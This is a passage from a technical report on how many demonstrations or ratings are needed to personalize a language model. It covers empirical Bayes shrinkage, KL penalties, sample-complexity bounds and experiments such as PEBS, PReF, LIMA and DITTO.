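Take six invented users with four emails each and σ² = 1, and set the base model's score at zero. Suppose their averages are 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. The squares add up to 3.0, so the observed variance around the base model is 0.5. The sampling variance is 0.25, which leaves τ̂² = 0.25 and λ = σ²/τ̂² = 4. B is 0.5, and every user's estimate moves halfway toward the base model. (The James–Stein factor for the same data is 4 × 0.25/3.0, or 0.33. It is smaller because dividing by a noisy S overstates B on average, and the k − 2 corrects for that.)

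The table compares these users with two variations. In the first, every average is half as far from the base model. In the second, the base model is stiffer and every user scores one point higher relative to it.

| | Original users | Half as far away | Stiffer base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed variance around the base | 0.50 | 0.125 | 2.10 |
| Estimated τ² | 0.25 | 0 | 1.85 |
| λ | 4 | infinite | 0.54 |
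| B with four emails | 0.50 | 1 | 0.12 |

When the users are half as far from the base model, their averages vary less than sampling noise alone would produce. The estimate of τ² is therefore zero, and the rule ignores the emails and gives everyone the base model. A zero estimate doesn't establish that these users all write alike. Even when users vary according to the running example's prior, the estimate is zero about 19% of the time with six users and about 3% of the time with twenty.

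The stiffer base model causes a different problem. The users are no more varied than before, but they are all on the same side of the target, and the calculation counts their shared distance from it as part of τ². This leads to very little shrinkage and an average error of about 0.22. If we shrink toward the users' average instead, as Efron and Morris did with the players, τ̂² returns to 0.24 and the error to about 0.14, even after allowing for the uncertainty in that average. For a language model, this would mean fine-tuning first on all users' demonstrations together, then using the resulting model as the reference for each user. Adjusting the weight of a KL penalty toward the original base model can't make this correction.

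Users rarely supply the same number of demonstrations, but a single penalty still works for all of them, because only B depends on n. Efron and Morris show this with infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The estimated B ranged from 0.10 in the cities with the most precise rates to 0.88 in the city with the least precise rate. The highest measured rate, 0.293 above expectation, was so noisy that its estimate dropped to 0.035, while the next highest fell only from 0.214 to 0.192.

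The estimated variance between cities was 0.0122 with a standard error of 0.0041, or about a third of the estimate, even with 36 cities. The final estimates are not very sensitive to mistakes in τ², because the average error is lowest at the correct value and changes little near it. In the running example, doubling or halving τ² raises the error with four emails from 0.125 to 0.139.

### What can serve as the many problems?

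A developer usually wants one behavior from one model, so it may not be obvious where to find the other problems. The most natural choice is other users. This assumes that the new user is drawn from the same population and that nothing the developer knows in advance sets that user apart. This is the difficulty behind the textbook chapter's question, "Which others?" If the population mixes lawyers with teenagers, a single τ² will be too large for either group and the common center will suit neither. If the developer knows something relevant about the users, she can make the target depend on it. In the chapter's example, kidney function declines with age, and the method shrinks each person's estimate toward the regression line's value for that age. An email assistant could similarly shrink each user's estimate toward a target based on job title.

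Other tasks can also be used to set the penalty. A company that has adapted a model to thirty house styles could measure how far each version ended up from the base model and use the spread to choose the penalty for the next style. This assumes that the next style is about as unusual as the earlier ones and that distances are comparable across tasks. Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, apply the same idea to the prompts in a training batch. They train a policy that schedules the steps of an image generator, and to reduce noise they compare each reward with an estimate of the average reward for its prompt. That average is unreliable with only a few samples per prompt, so they shrink it toward the batch average. They estimate the variance between prompts by the subtraction described above, with the same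 cutoff at zero, and their proof that this lowers the error requires at least three prompts.

The remaining possibility is to treat one behavior as many problems. Hong and Li's email system has 20 style features, which is plenty for James–Stein even with a single user. If each feature has a sampling variance of 0.25 and the user is 0.5 away from the base model on all of them, the average error per feature is at most 0.143 under a bound in Efron and Morris's paper, compared with 0.25 without shrinkage. The bound applies to the total error over all features. The features don't have to be related, but their errors must be independent and on a common scale. One unusually chatty email is likely to shift sentence length, punctuation and greeting together, and if all 20 features always moved together, they would amount to one problem. Using one B for every feature also assumes that the user departs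 from the base model about as much in her greetings as in her vocabulary.

With one user and one feature, the subtraction still produces a number, but not a useful one. The formula becomes

τ̂² = max(0, (x − μ0)² − σ²/n),

where x is that user's average. In the running example with four emails, the true τ² is 0.25. The estimate is zero 52% of the time, in which case the developer discards the emails. When it isn't zero it can be almost anything. A user whose emails average 1.2 gives an estimate of 1.19, nearly five times the true value. The same noisy average has to serve both as the evidence about her style and as the evidence about how far to trust it. More emails would show where this user stands, but she would still be only one draw from the population, and a single draw says very little about spread. If we wanted to estimate the center too, there would be no variation left at all. In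 one dimension a prior can still help a great deal, as it does throughout the running example, but its strength has to come from somewhere other than the behavior itself.

Instead of using the subtraction, a developer can estimate τ² from many problems by choosing the value that makes all the data most probable. Efron and Morris began their estimate for the cities this way.

### Shrinking the calibration of a reward model

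Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied the method to people who rate chatbot responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people mark generously and others harshly, and some use only a narrow part of the scale. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences ignores these differences. PEBS gives each rater j a straight line,

rating = α_j × (reward model's score) + β_j,

and fits the slope α_j and offset β_j to that person's own ratings. It then estimates how much slopes and offsets vary across raters, using the subtraction with its cutoff at zero, and shrinks each person's values toward the population's. The reward model itself, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, does not change.

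The ratings came from PRISM, a data set of conversations with chatbots by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Raj used the 1,394 raters with at least six usable ratings. On ratings held out from the fitting, the typical (root mean square) error was 25.52 points with one shared line for everyone, 23.73 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.33 with shrinkage. Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the shared line, but separate lines without shrinkage gave about four fifths of that reduction. When Raj held out whole conversations instead of random ratings, shrinkage reduced the error by 5.9% compared with the shared line.

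The variances Raj reports explain why shrinkage added so little to the separate fits. The noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 23.5 points, and the offsets have a variance of 115.7 across raters. The ratio of the two variances, 23.5²/115.7, gives a prior sample size of about five ratings. For someone who has rated 50 responses, the population's offset gets less than 10% of the weight, so her shrunken line is almost the same as the line fitted to her ratings alone.

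With fewer ratings, the choice of method matters more. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the shared line. Shrinkage beat the shared line from five ratings onward but did worse near three. With the correct variances, shrinkage should on average do at least as well as the shared line at any sample size, because it could put all the weight on that line. Its worse result suggests that the estimated variances, or the normal model behind them, are unreliable with so few ratings. Raj instead attributes the result to the trade-off between bias and variance, and recommends using the shared line until a person has given five ratings.

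The normal model also matters for Raj's formula, which uses a small pilot sample to predict the improvement. For PRISM, the formula predicted 8.4%, close to the actual figure. For MultiPref, a data set with five-point preference ratings, it predicted 18%, but the improvement was only 0.5%.

PEBS shrinks a calibration, not a policy. A line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, and the accuracy of predicting people's choices between pairs was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. Shrinking the offsets alone gave a 7.5% improvement, and some of this gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores. So PEBS mostly estimates how generously a person rates responses. These results are good evidence that τ² can be estimated from real people and put to use, but they don't show how well a model would imitate any of them.

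The gains also failed to carry over to some other models. Raj used HelpSteer2, a data set that doesn't identify its raters, and treated its five scoring attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, as if they were five people. Five attributes are a poor substitute for a population of raters. With reward models trained to score coherence, the gains reversed on two of the three models that Raj groups as Llama-family. The error nearly tripled on Llama-3-8B and more than doubled on Yi-1.5-34B, while the gain on Mistral-Small-22B was 20%. When Raj trained the same three models to score verbosity, the gains on coherence were about 42% for all of them. In the two failures, the reward model gave nearly the same score to every response, which Raj treats as a symptom and not as a proven cause. The reversals don't contradict the PRISM result, since shrinkage helped there with all three reward models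 Raj tried, including a small Llama.

### Learning how users differ

PEBS assumes that users differ in only two known ways, slope and offset. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the ways from data. Their method, PReF, represents the reward for user i as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions,

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iJ φ_J(x, y),

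where x is the prompt and y the response. Training on many users' choices between pairs of responses yields the functions φ, and for a new user only the J weights remain to be found. In one data set, with a budget of 40 answers per user, there was little benefit in going beyond six functions. An automatic labeling of the functions learned from another data set produced descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal".

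PReF finds a new user's weights by logistic regression, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. This is shrinkage toward the base model, because a user whose weights are all zero has no preference between any two responses, so there is no reward to move the model away from its default. The researchers choose the strength of the penalty. PReF learns from other users the directions in which people vary, but it doesn't estimate how far they vary, which empirical Bayes would add.

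One of PReF's training sets had 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for short answers, and 100 stated preferences. For new simulated users, PReF scored 77% after they answered five questions, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. The paper's table labels these figures as win rates against the original model's responses, but its text describes them as how well the method predicts choices. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to do as well. PReF asks about the pair of responses for which its prediction is most uncertain, and 15 such questions helped more than 40 random ones.

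Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the functions learned from simulated users on 28 volunteers. After each volunteer had given 15 answers, the group preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This suggests that the prior learned from simulated users was of some use for real people. They used simulated users because the method requires many users to judge the same pairs of responses, and most existing data sets lack that overlap.

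In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to infer a user's reward function directly from her answers. The network is a neural process, a type trained on many small data sets so that it can make predictions for a new one from a few examples. In each round of training, it receives between zero and ten choices by one user and has to predict 20 others by the same user. It has to learn from the training population how much a few answers should change its predictions, without an explicit τ² or a formula for B.

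In a test with artificial data and two equally common types of user, the network's accuracy was 75.2% with no answers, the same as a model that treats everyone alike. It rose to 80.0% with one answer, 88.2% with three, 93.6% with five and 97.2% with ten. The second test used real chatbot responses and two simulated types of user, one always choosing the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. It included only pairs of responses on which the two types disagree, so a single model for everyone was right half the time. With ten answers, the network came close to the accuracy of models trained separately for each type.

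Ten answers go a long way here because the prior has only two possibilities, and the answers only have to show which one applies. How quickly they do so depends on the questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues calculate the error of an ideal guess about the user's type after a single choice as

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

where ρ is the correlation between the helpfulness and honesty of responses. If the two are perfectly opposed, one answer settles the matter. If they are unrelated the guess is wrong 25% of the time, and if they always go together it is wrong half the time, since both types of user would make the same choice.

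Unlike PEBS and PReF, the neural process can also change the policy itself. In a second version, a network takes up to six of a user's choices and adjusts the internal workings of gemma-2b, a small language model. The researchers trained it with direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. This version also adapted to both types of user as it received more choices. However, it learned from preferences between pairs of responses rather than from demonstrations, and its training still used a fixed β to keep the policy near a reference model.

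## How many demonstrations does the theory call for?

Kobalczyk and colleagues' network only had to tell two types of user apart. Estimating one user's style to a chosen accuracy requires a different formula. The number of demonstrations needed also changes if the developer only wants good predictions of the user's next email, or if the user scores the model's responses instead of supplying her own.

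### Estimating a trait

For a trait such as the informality score, the demonstrations outweigh the base model once n exceeds n0. In the running example that happens at the fifth email. Having more than half the weight doesn't make the estimate accurate, though. The average squared error for users who follow the prior, σ²/(n0 + n), can also be written as

τ²n0 / (n0 + n).

This starts at τ² and has halved by the time n reaches n0. To bring it down to a chosen level e, the user must supply

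n = n0(τ²/e − 1)

emails. With τ² = 0.25 and n0 = 4, an error of 0.125 takes 4 emails, 0.05 takes 16, and 0.025 takes 36. Cutting the original error to a hundredth takes 396.

Since τ²n0 equals σ², the same formula can be written as n = σ²/e − n0. The plain average needs σ²/e emails, so the prior reduces the number needed by n0, whatever accuracy the developer wants. If n0 is four, that is half of the emails when the plain average needs eight, but only 1% when it needs 400.

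These are averages over users, and an unusual user needs more. For someone at a distance of 1 from the base model, which is twice τ, reaching an error of 0.05 takes 25 emails. The plain average would need only 20, so the prior adds five emails for her.

Only emails that show the trait count toward n. If she turns down an invitation in one email out of ten, and the same variances apply to how she does it, she would need to provide about 160 emails to include 16 refusals.

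### Choosing between rival readings

Often the developer doesn't need a number but has to decide between a few readings of what the user wants. For a language model these might be different personas, characters with their own traits that it learned to simulate in pretraining. Suppose that a rival reading starts out R times as probable as the target. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so in logarithms the contributions add up. If the target is the true reading, a demonstration favors it by D nats on average, where D is KL(target || rival) averaged over the prompts. The two readings reach even odds after about

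n = ln R / D

demonstrations. For 95% confidence in the target, the odds must be 19 to 1 in its favor, which takes about (ln R + ln 19)/D. The table uses R = 1,000, for which ln R is 6.9.

| How the readings differ on the prompts shown | D (nats) | Even odds | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target jokes in 90% of replies, rival in 1% | 3.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Target always jokes, rival half the time | 0.7 | 10 | 14 |
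| Target opens with "Hey" 50% of the time, rival 43% | 0.01 | 690 | 985 |
| No difference | 0 | never | never |

The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, R. If the rival starts out a million times as probable instead of a thousand, ln R doubles, so with D = 0.7, reaching even odds takes 20 demonstrations instead of 10. Reducing D from 0.7 to 0.01 multiplies the number by 70.

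When D is small, the result also depends heavily on luck. After 690 demonstrations with D = 0.01, the accumulated evidence averages 6.9 nats with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the odds can easily be off by a factor of 40 in either direction. A developer who wants a 95% chance of reaching 95% confidence would need about 2,000 demonstrations.

The first few demonstrations may also barely change the model's behavior. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives the probability of the next example from the prior probabilities of the tasks and the probability each task gives to an example, under the simplifying assumption that all the examples are identical. If we apply this reasoning to the second row of the table, the model starts with a 50% chance of joking, because it almost certainly follows the rival. That chance is only 52% after five jokes, 75% after ten, and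 over 98% after fifteen. A developer who stopped at five might conclude that demonstrations don't work, even though each one had doubled the odds of the target.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a version of this result for language models that learn from examples in a prompt. They assume the pretraining text is a mixture of tasks and the new task is one of them. The likelihood of any rival task relative to the true one then shrinks exponentially, with an exponent that depends on the number of examples times the smallest KL divergence between the true task and a rival. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy and confidence is therefore at most polynomial in the problem's parameters, such as the length of an example and the logarithm of the inverse prior probability.

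Their proof requires the examples to be nearly independent, every task to have at least some minimum prior probability, and every character to have a probability of at least c2 in any context. It also requires the tasks to be very easy to distinguish. Even if the examples are exactly independent, the divergence per example must exceed 8 ln(1/c2). With an alphabet of 100 characters, c2 can't be more than 1/100, so each example must favor the true task by at least 37 nats. By the simple formula, that is about five times the evidence needed to overturn prior odds of 1,000 to 1. An email of several hundred characters could supply 37 nats if two styles differed throughout, but a preference for one greeting over another could not. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such small differences, which are the cases where a developer would most want to know how many examples to collect.

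### Predicting well without identifying the target

A user may not care which reading the system has settled on, as long as it predicts what she would write. For this purpose a Bayesian can average the predictions of all the readings, weighted by their current probabilities. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, presents a bound on how much this costs, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff. Let w be the prior weight on the target. The mixture's log-loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to what the user actually wrote. Over any number of demonstrations, its total log-loss exceeds the target's by at most

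ln(1/w).

The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is a sum over readings, and one term is w times the target's probability, so the mixture's probability is at least w times the target's. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the bound.

If the target has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the total excess is at most 6.9 nats, however many emails the user writes. The average excess per email is therefore at most 0.1 nats after 69 emails, and that limit keeps falling as the user writes more. The bound doesn't depend on D, and the table suggests why. When D is 0.01, it takes 690 demonstrations to overcome the rival, but following the rival adds only 0.01 nats of excess per demonstration, or 6.9 nats in all. When D is 0.7, each demonstration adds 70 times as much excess, but it takes only one-seventieth as many demonstrations to overcome the rival, so the total is about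 the same.

When D is zero, the rival predicts the demonstrations as well as the intended reading does, so the mixture may keep following it however many demonstrations are added. This is harmless only if future prompts resemble the demonstrated ones. Suppose all the user's jokes were in replies to friends, and the rival reading is that she jokes only with friends. The bound then guarantees excellent predictions of her emails to friends, but it doesn't cover an email to her manager.

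A numerical trait has infinitely many possible values, so no single value has positive prior weight. Hutter shows that in such cases the bound grows with the logarithm of n, because the mixture has to estimate the value more and more precisely. In the running example, the expected total excess, averaged over users, is ½ ln(1 + n/n0), which is 0.35 nats after four emails and 0.90 after twenty. With 20 independent traits of the same kind, it would be about 18 nats after twenty emails.

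The bound applies to a mixture, but a fine-tuned network is a single set of weights. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* considers predictors that pick the one model giving the shortest combined description of itself and the data. For these predictors, the bound on total squared error is exponentially larger, and in general no better bound is possible. With a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound is on the order of 1,000 instead of 7.

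PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds are more useful for a fitted model, because they limit its loss on new data in terms of its loss on the data it was fitted to. A developer fixes a prior over models before seeing the demonstrations and can then choose any distribution q over models. A typical bound on q's expected loss is q's average loss on the demonstrations plus two terms. One depends on how confident the developer wants to be, and the other grows with KL(q || prior) and shrinks as n increases. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) describes the KL term as a measure of how far the posterior contracts relative to the prior.

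When the loss is log-loss, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains, the q that minimizes

average log-loss on the data + KL(q || prior)/n

is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) adds that minimizing the bound is equivalent to maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. We can recover Solomonoff's bound from this. Multiplied by n, the minimum is the mixture's total log-loss. Putting all of q on the target would give the target's log-loss plus ln(1/w), and the minimum can't be higher than that.

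If the prior is a normal distribution of width s around the base weights w0, and q is a normal distribution of the same width around the tuned weights w, the KL term is ‖w − w0‖²/(2s²). A tuned model that has stayed close to its base is therefore more likely to do as well on the user's next emails as on the ones she supplied. The simplest PAC-Bayes bounds require a bounded loss, so they don't directly cover log-loss, which grows without limit as the probability a model gives a real email approaches zero.

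Without a prior, the numbers become hopeless. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyzes imitation by plain maximum likelihood. If the demonstrator's behavior is one of M candidates, then with probability 1 − δ the squared Hellinger distance between the fitted behavior and the real one is at most

2 ln(M/δ)/n.

Squared Hellinger distance also measures how far apart two distributions are, here on a scale from 0 to 2. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, about 200 demonstrations guarantee a distance of at most 0.1. But if the candidates are all the possible settings of a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln M is about 11 billion. If such a network can learn anything from five emails, it is because its earlier training has already made most of those settings very improbable.

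Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, show that the shape of the prior matters for unusual targets. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they bound the average divergence between the tasks it considers plausible and the true one. The main term is proportional to

ln(1/prior density at the target)/n.

For a target far from the center of a normal prior, the negative log of the prior density grows as the square of the distance. For the heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution, it grows only as the logarithm of the distance. At a distance of 10 units, leaving out constants, the value is 100 for the normal prior and 9 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the predictor needs about a tenth as many examples with the t-distribution. Transformers trained on regression problems from heavy-tailed priors did better on distant tasks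 and slightly worse on typical ones than those trained on problems from normal priors, as long as training included enough different tasks. A quadratic penalty toward the base model corresponds to the normal prior, so a model with this penalty adapts particularly slowly to a very unusual user.

### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the user rates responses and the developer has to infer a reward from the ratings. The standard simplified setting is the contextual bandit, in which the model gives one response to each prompt and the response gets a noisy score. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies this setting with a reverse KL penalty. The paper weights the penalty by 1/η, so a larger η means a weaker pull toward the base model, the opposite of β in this report.

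Let ε be the acceptable shortfall from the best possible penalized reward, and N the number of reward functions that are distinguishable at the relevant precision. For small ε and η > 4, Zhao and colleagues prove that on some problems every algorithm needs at least the order of

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × ln N

scores. Without a penalty the requirement is of the order of ln N/ε². Take β = 0.1, so that η = 10, and let ε = 0.003 and N = 1,000. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give 23,000 scores with the penalty and 770,000 without it.

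The difference comes from how much loss an error in the estimated reward causes. Without a penalty, the model gives the response with the highest estimated reward, so an error of size Δ can reduce the reward by an amount proportional to Δ. With a penalty, the objective is curved around its optimum, and a small error causes a loss of at most about ηΔ². Since Δ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, this loss does too, whereas without the penalty the loss shrinks only as 1/√n.

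However, the penalty reduces the number of scores needed partly by setting an easier goal. ε measures the shortfall from the penalized optimum, and a strong penalty moves that optimum toward the base model. Suppose the joke has a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If the base model gives the joke a probability of 1%, the penalized optimum gives it 99.6%. If the base probability is one in a million, the optimum gives it only 2%, and a learner that reached this optimum would have a shortfall of zero even though the model almost never made the joke.

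The upper bound also depends on how well the base model covers the possible responses. Zhao and colleagues compare any two candidate reward functions. Their coverage coefficient, written K here, is the smallest number for which the squared difference between the two on any response is at most K times their average squared difference on the base model's own responses. A low K means that the base model's responses reveal any difference that matters. With rewards on a fixed scale, their algorithm needs the order of

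max(η²K, η/ε) × ln N

scores. It first collects scores for the base model's responses, then trains an intermediate model and collects scores for that model's responses. If two reward functions differ only on a joke that the base model makes 1% of the time, K is 100, and with the numbers above the bound comes to about 69,000. For a joke with a base probability of one in a million, it is about 690 million.

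If the user compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them, the bound for the corresponding algorithm includes a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 150 when B = 5. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the nonlinear relationship between rewards and choices.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that, for learning from a fixed data set, it is necessary and sufficient for the base model to cover the optimal model's responses, so it does not need to cover every possible response. Coverage is measured by C, the highest ratio of a response's probability under the optimal model to its probability under the base model.

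*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) derives nearly exact rates for S prompts with A possible responses each and n scores. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case shortfall is ηSAC/n under a strong penalty and √(SAC/n) under a weak one. The shortfall hardly shrinks until there are about 10 × SAC × ln A scores, or about 460,000 for one prompt, 100 responses and C = 100. The threshold is this high because the calculation treats the responses as unrelated, so a score for one joke provides no information about a similar one. For language models, where A is the number of possible texts, only a reward model that generalizes between responses can make the problem manageable.

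Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that the number of scores needed also grows as 1/ε with a forward penalty, although their upper bound includes C² and their lower bound doesn't include C. They also point out that the reverse penalty is infinite for responses the base model never gives, which rules those responses out. The forward penalty stays finite for them, so the optimum may depend on responses that have no scores in the data.

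Learning from scores takes many samples when the behavior is rare, because the model must produce the behavior before anyone can score it. According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), later training can succeed if and only if the pretrained model gives enough probability to high-quality responses. The same condition applies to best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the best. A model that makes the joke one time in a million needs a million attempts on average to produce it once, whereas a user can supply it in one demonstration by writing it herself.

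### Which demonstrations to collect

Under the formula ln R/D, a developer can reduce the number of demonstrations needed by starting from a base model that makes the target less improbable or by collecting demonstrations with a larger D. Collecting better demonstrations is usually easier. In the example of the user who jokes with her friends, another reply to a friend doesn't show whether she jokes with everyone. A reply to her manager has D = 3.8, as in the first row of the table, if she jokes in 90% of such replies under one reading and 1% under the other. Two or three of those replies would settle the question. Each provides as much evidence as more than five demonstrations with D = 0.7, or about 380 with D = 0.01.

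To find such prompts, the developer first has to think of the rival readings. She could then describe each reading to the base model in a prompt and compare the probabilities it gives to a candidate demonstration. This would roughly estimate how strongly the demonstration favors the target, but only over the rivals she has thought of.

Near-duplicates add little because their errors have common causes. If the noise in any two emails has a correlation of ρ, then n emails carry as much information about the trait as

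n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, twenty emails are worth about four, and even an unlimited number would be worth only five. In the running example, the average squared error would then never fall below 0.11, so an error of 0.05 would be out of reach. Five emails from different months, to different people, may be more useful than fifty from one thread.

For the same reason, a long demonstration doesn't count as many short ones. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* makes this point about multi-step demonstrations. More steps don't in general reduce the error, because the steps within a demonstration depend on one another. If the user was in a bad mood when she wrote a 500-word email, all 500 words may reflect it.

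### Where language models break the assumptions

Even without correlated noise, the demonstrations aren't independent, because users choose which ones to provide. Someone who sends her five funniest emails overstates how often she jokes, and the formulas don't correct for this selection. The order of the demonstrations can matter too because, as Fan notes, transformers process them in sequence and can have biases that depend on position.

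The formulas also assume that one of the readings is correct. If none is, more demonstrations increase confidence in whichever fits best. Suppose a user jokes in 70% of her replies, but the only available readings are 50% and 90%. Each reply favors the 50% reading by 0.07 nats on average. After 100 replies the odds for it are more than 1,000 to 1, although it is wrong. Hutter's bound still applies when the target is outside the class, if a close substitute is inside it, but the bound then includes the total divergence between the two. For independent demonstrations, this total grows in proportion to n.

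If the prior gives the target no probability, R is infinite and no number of demonstrations is enough. Consistent with this, Azizian and Hasan find that the error doesn't vanish when the prior density at the target is zero. A language model's softmax gives every text a nonzero probability, but it can be extremely small. A response of 20 tokens, each with a base probability of 1%, has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, or a surprisal of 92 nats. The formulas, however, need the prior probability of a way of behaving, not of a single text. Some ways of behaving may be impossible to reach in training, for example if the developer uses a low-rank adapter that excludes the necessary changes to the weights.

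No one can read that prior probability off a network's weights, so a developer can't look up R. She can still use the formulas to see how the required number of demonstrations changes with R, D and n0, but to find the number itself she has to train models on different numbers of demonstrations and test them.

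## How many demonstrations have sufficed in experiments?

In the best-known experiment, 1,000 demonstrations were enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on that many prompts and responses. The model had only been pretrained to continue text, so the demonstrations had to turn it into an assistant. The researchers took 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or edited the other 250 in a uniform style. They used the ordinary supervised loss without a KL penalty, but they stopped early, choosing by hand a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

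On 300 test prompts, people rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues had collected LIMA's training examples to test what they call the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. They took these results as strong support for the hypothesis.

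Some narrower behaviors took far fewer examples. Adding 30 dialogues greatly improved LIMA's multi-turn conversation. With only 13 demonstrations of refusing harmful requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, though it did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied prompts and better responses raised the quality ratings, but adding more similar examples did little, as we would expect if near-duplicates carry little new information.

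### What later work made of the 1,000 examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on 100 to 10,000 examples of one task at a time. They confirmed the hypothesis for style. They sorted the mistakes Llama-3 models made in math and multi-step question answering, and found that improvements in formatting leveled off by 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. Accuracy on each task rose roughly as a power of the number of examples.

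The choice of examples also mattered. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of a set of grade-school math problems, while the same model trained on 1,000 math examples solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using LIMA's evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the math-trained model's 0.24%. A model can therefore get a high preference score by learning only how good answers look, without learning the task.

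Under shrinkage, the weight on the data, n/(n + n0), levels off once n is well past n0, but a power law doesn't level off. The two are compatible if a task draws on many skills, each with its own n0, because the sum of many such curves can look like a power law over a wide range of n. Formatting would have an n0 well below 100, and some kinds of reasoning would have an n0 in the thousands.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures adaptation in bits instead of examples. It defines the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when given access to the model's weights. The program may contain compressed training examples, a small update to the weights or a prompt. Programs of 151 kilobytes or less were enough for strong performance on some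 tasks. This answers critics who take the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off quickly, because a short program can be enough for a good score even if the last few points require a much longer one.

Models that were only pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models needed programs several orders of magnitude shorter. These lengths are upper bounds because nobody can compute the shortest program. In terms of Solomonoff's bound, post-training seems to raise the prior weight of useful behaviors, so later demonstrations need to shift the model less.

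### Seven demonstrations of one person's writing

A user who wants emails in her own style won't write 1,000 of them. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed a method for fewer than ten demonstrations, called DITTO. It starts from an instruction-tuned model, in their experiments Mistral 7B Instruct, and has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, stopping before it has memorized them.
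2. Have the current model write ten responses to each demonstrated prompt, and assume that the user would prefer her own response to all of them.
3. Train the model on pairs of responses. In 70% of the pairs, a demonstration beats a response from the current model. In 20% it beats a response from an earlier version, and in the remaining 10% a later version's response beats an earlier one's.
4. After ten updates, go back to the second step with the new model. A full run has 40 updates.

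Seven demonstrations produce 70 comparisons in the first round and more in each later round. The comparisons contain no new information about the user, but they show which of the model's habits to remove, whereas plain fine-tuning only makes the demonstrations more probable.

The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which builds the KL penalty into the loss. Solving the formula for the reward-tilted distribution for the reward gives

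r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z,

where π_ref is the reference model. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, DPO minimizes

−log S(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), with S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With a larger β, the model can express a given preference while departing less from the reference. DITTO used a β of 0.05, at which 95% confidence in a preference requires the two log-ratios to differ by 59 nats, or about 0.3 nats per token if the difference builds up over a 200-token email.

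The reference model stays fixed throughout. Shaikh and colleagues describe it as the model produced by the first step, so the pull is toward a model that has already learned something from the demonstrations rather than toward the original Mistral.

DITTO was tested on 20 authors, ten of emails and blog posts and ten of news articles, using seven demonstrations per author. GPT-4 compared two texts generated by different methods with a real text by the author, and chose the generated text that sounded more like the author. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each method won.

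| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| SPIN, another self-comparison method | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| Mistral, seven examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
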